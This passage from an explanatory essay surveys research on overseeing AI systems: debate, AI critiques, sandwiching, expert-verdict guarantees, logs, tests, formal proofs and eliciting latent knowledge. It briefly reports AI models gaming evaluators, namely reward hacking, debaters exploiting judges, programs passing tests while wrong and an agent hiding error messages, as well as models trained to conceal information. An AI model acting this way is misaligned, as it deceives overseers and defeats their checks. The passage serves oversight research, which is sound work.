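The early experiments mostly tested debate as a remedy for missing facts. In the 2018 paper, an image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two competing agents chose which ones to reveal. Later studies asked people to judge answers to questions about a long text that they couldn't read. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help these judges. But in 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were 84% accurate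 after debates between people, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%.

In the successful studies, debaters could quote from the hidden text, and judges could trust the quotations. Part of the gain therefore came from giving judges facts they lacked, and that part is little evidence that debate helps someone who has the text but can't understand it.

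More recent studies test judges who lack knowledge of the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. After a debate, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. After consultancy, accuracy among those with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts to judge statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

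The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that the 57.6% accuracy after debate is better than guessing. A second group, who read a debate before discussing it together, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. That gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes the overall effect more believable. The discussion itself did not improve accuracy further. Judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample.

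AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall was not statistically significant. A protocol that helps people may therefore not work if a developer replaces them with a cheaper AI judge.

The human judges in both studies mostly lacked knowledge they could have looked up. Neither study tested people who had the facts, the training and plenty of time but still couldn't follow the argument, so the case for debate as a remedy for limited reasoning capacity is still theoretical. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of debate training. In one, it reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

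### AI critics and their false alarms

A simpler form of assistance is an AI-written critique that lists possible flaws. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that such critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

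Critiques help evaluators who lack time more than those who lack expertise, because it takes expertise to spot false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags 18 of those and 16 of the 80 sound ones. An expert programmer who is short of time can go straight to the flagged lines and dismiss most of the false alarms. A novice who can't check the critic's claims has to accept or ignore them, and accepting them all means rejecting 16 sound programs.

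The way an assistant presents its findings also affects how appropriately people trust it. In 2025, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. It improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

Critics may also become less useful as the systems they check improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study of a weak judge who sees a critic's argument next to a proposed answer, cites a comparison of four oversight games by Joshua Engels and colleagues. Success rates in all four games fell as the system being overseen grew stronger, although debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system.

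### Scoring assisted non-experts against experts

To test whether AI help makes up for missing expertise, researchers need questions that someone else can answer correctly. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, an approach that uses a model that knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model, and researchers judge the results against the experts' answers.

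Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 with exam questions and a timed reading task. People who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. But people can get this result without evaluating any of the model's arguments, by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-choice questions and would score 55% by guessing the others, while the model is right 75% of the time on any question. With this strategy, the person scores 85%. If the model is right 99% of the time, the strategy scores 99.4%, only 0.4 points more than the model alone.

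Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Bowman's data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. In the researchers' own study, 192 participants answered questions that few of them would know the answers to, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model, significantly worse than the model's own 75%.

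Some participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. The arguments helped them when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their performance overall. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

The models in these studies date from 2023 or earlier. A stronger model might explain its answers better, but it would also be harder to beat. Sandwiching also becomes difficult to run once the model outperforms the experts, as the leading models now do on GPQA.

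### How many expert verdicts a guarantee needs

Organisations still usually use expert judgement as the standard for deciding whether to trust an AI system's work. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, ask how many expert verdicts an organisation needs before it can release some AI answers without review. In their setting, one AI model writes and revises answers and another scores them. The organisation releases answers with high enough scores and sends the other tasks to experts. It wants to be confident that the error rate among released answers is no higher than a tolerance α.

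They prove that the number of expert verdicts, n, must satisfy

n ≥ constant × (ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η)) / Δ²

Here δ is the acceptable chance of approving a rule with too many errors, and η is the acceptable chance of missing the organisation's automation target when a good enough rule exists. The margin Δ is how far that rule's error rate lies below the tolerance.

The proof compares two situations in which the AI models produce the same answers and scores. In one, the error rate is slightly below α − Δ, and in the other it is slightly above α. Running the models more often can't distinguish the two, because only the experts' verdicts differ. With a tolerance (α) of 5% and an acceptable chance of 10% for each of the two possible wrong conclusions, the proof's inequality requires at least about 360 verdicts for a margin (Δ) of 2 percentage points and about 1,560 for a margin of 1 point.

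Cho and Sun's own method needed more than this in a test on questions about financial reports. On average, it released 2.5% of answers after 1,000 verdicts and 24.2% after 5,000, with about 1.2% of them wrong. The verdicts came from corrected benchmark answers, not from experts at work. On a harder set of questions with the same 5% tolerance, the method released no answers in any of 30 attempts with 800 verdicts.

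The guarantee treats the experts' verdicts as correct by definition, so it doesn't protect against a mistake they all make. It also requires the AI models to stay fixed, but the policy changes during RLHF.

Each verdict can also carry more information if the evaluator gives a reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to pick up a large box. If evaluators always choose a large red box over a small blue one, the reward model may learn to reward the color instead of the size. Adding "because it is large" identifies the feature that matters. The evaluators' choices were already right, so the reason corrects what the developer infers from them.

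### Logs, tests and proofs

Fuller logs are the most direct remedy for missing facts. In the software installation example, a log the agent can't alter would show that it had added an instruction to discard error messages. But an evaluator who doesn't know what that instruction does would still miss the deception. A longer log can also overload an evaluator who is short of time.

Tests help in more cases. Running a program shows what it does and takes less time and skill than reading it. But a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. If a bug affects one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Training can also produce programs that pass the tests but are still wrong, as happened in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

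A formal proof can cover every input at once. Once the claim and its proof are written in a precise language, a proof assistant such as Lean checks that each step follows from the rules. Nobody has to read the proof to trust it, however long it is. Where a complete machine-checked proof exists, it could replace much of the specialist checking of the 722 mathematics manuscripts. Formal proof may be the strongest remedy available for evaluators' limited reasoning capacity.

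The proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. If the statement requires only that a sorting program always return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, so the statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, dividing by zero in Lean gives zero by convention, so a formula that works on paper may mean something unintended when a denominator is zero. Reading the statement takes much less time than reading the proof, but it requires expertise in both the subject and the formal language. If an AI system wrote both the statement and the proof, a person still has to check that the system didn't prove something easier than what was intended.

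A proof about software also depends on assumptions about everything around it. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the software connecting the verified parts to the outside world, and none were in the protocols that the developers had verified. A proof that a robot stops whenever its sensor detects a person likewise gives no protection if the sensor is broken. Formal proofs therefore help least when facts are missing, a problem that logs and better sensors address directly.

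### Facts that only the AI has

Sometimes no log or sensor records the important fact, but the AI system may have worked it out. In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting such facts out of a model. Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look normal, but the system might have to represent the theft internally to predict that footage.

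The developer could train a second network, called a reporter, to read the system's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training data would be cases where people know the answer. But two very different reporters would fit these data equally well. One answers from the system's own information, and the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. They disagree only when the footage fools people, which is when the developer most needs the reporter. Adding known tricks to the training data helps only with tricks the developer has thought of.

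Lang and Forré's proposal for belief models needs both kinds of answer, and a reliable reporter would supply the information the system has. Such a reporter could help with every limit. If the system has information about a security hole, the reporter could pass it to an evaluator who had no time to look for the hole or couldn't have found it. The reporter can't help if the system lacks that information too.

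Experiments have made some progress on easier versions of the problem. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name Bob. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use secret information while denying that they had it, and found several techniques that helped an auditor uncover it. The researchers in both studies could check whether a technique had worked because they already had the hidden information. Developers can't check this way when only the AI has the information.
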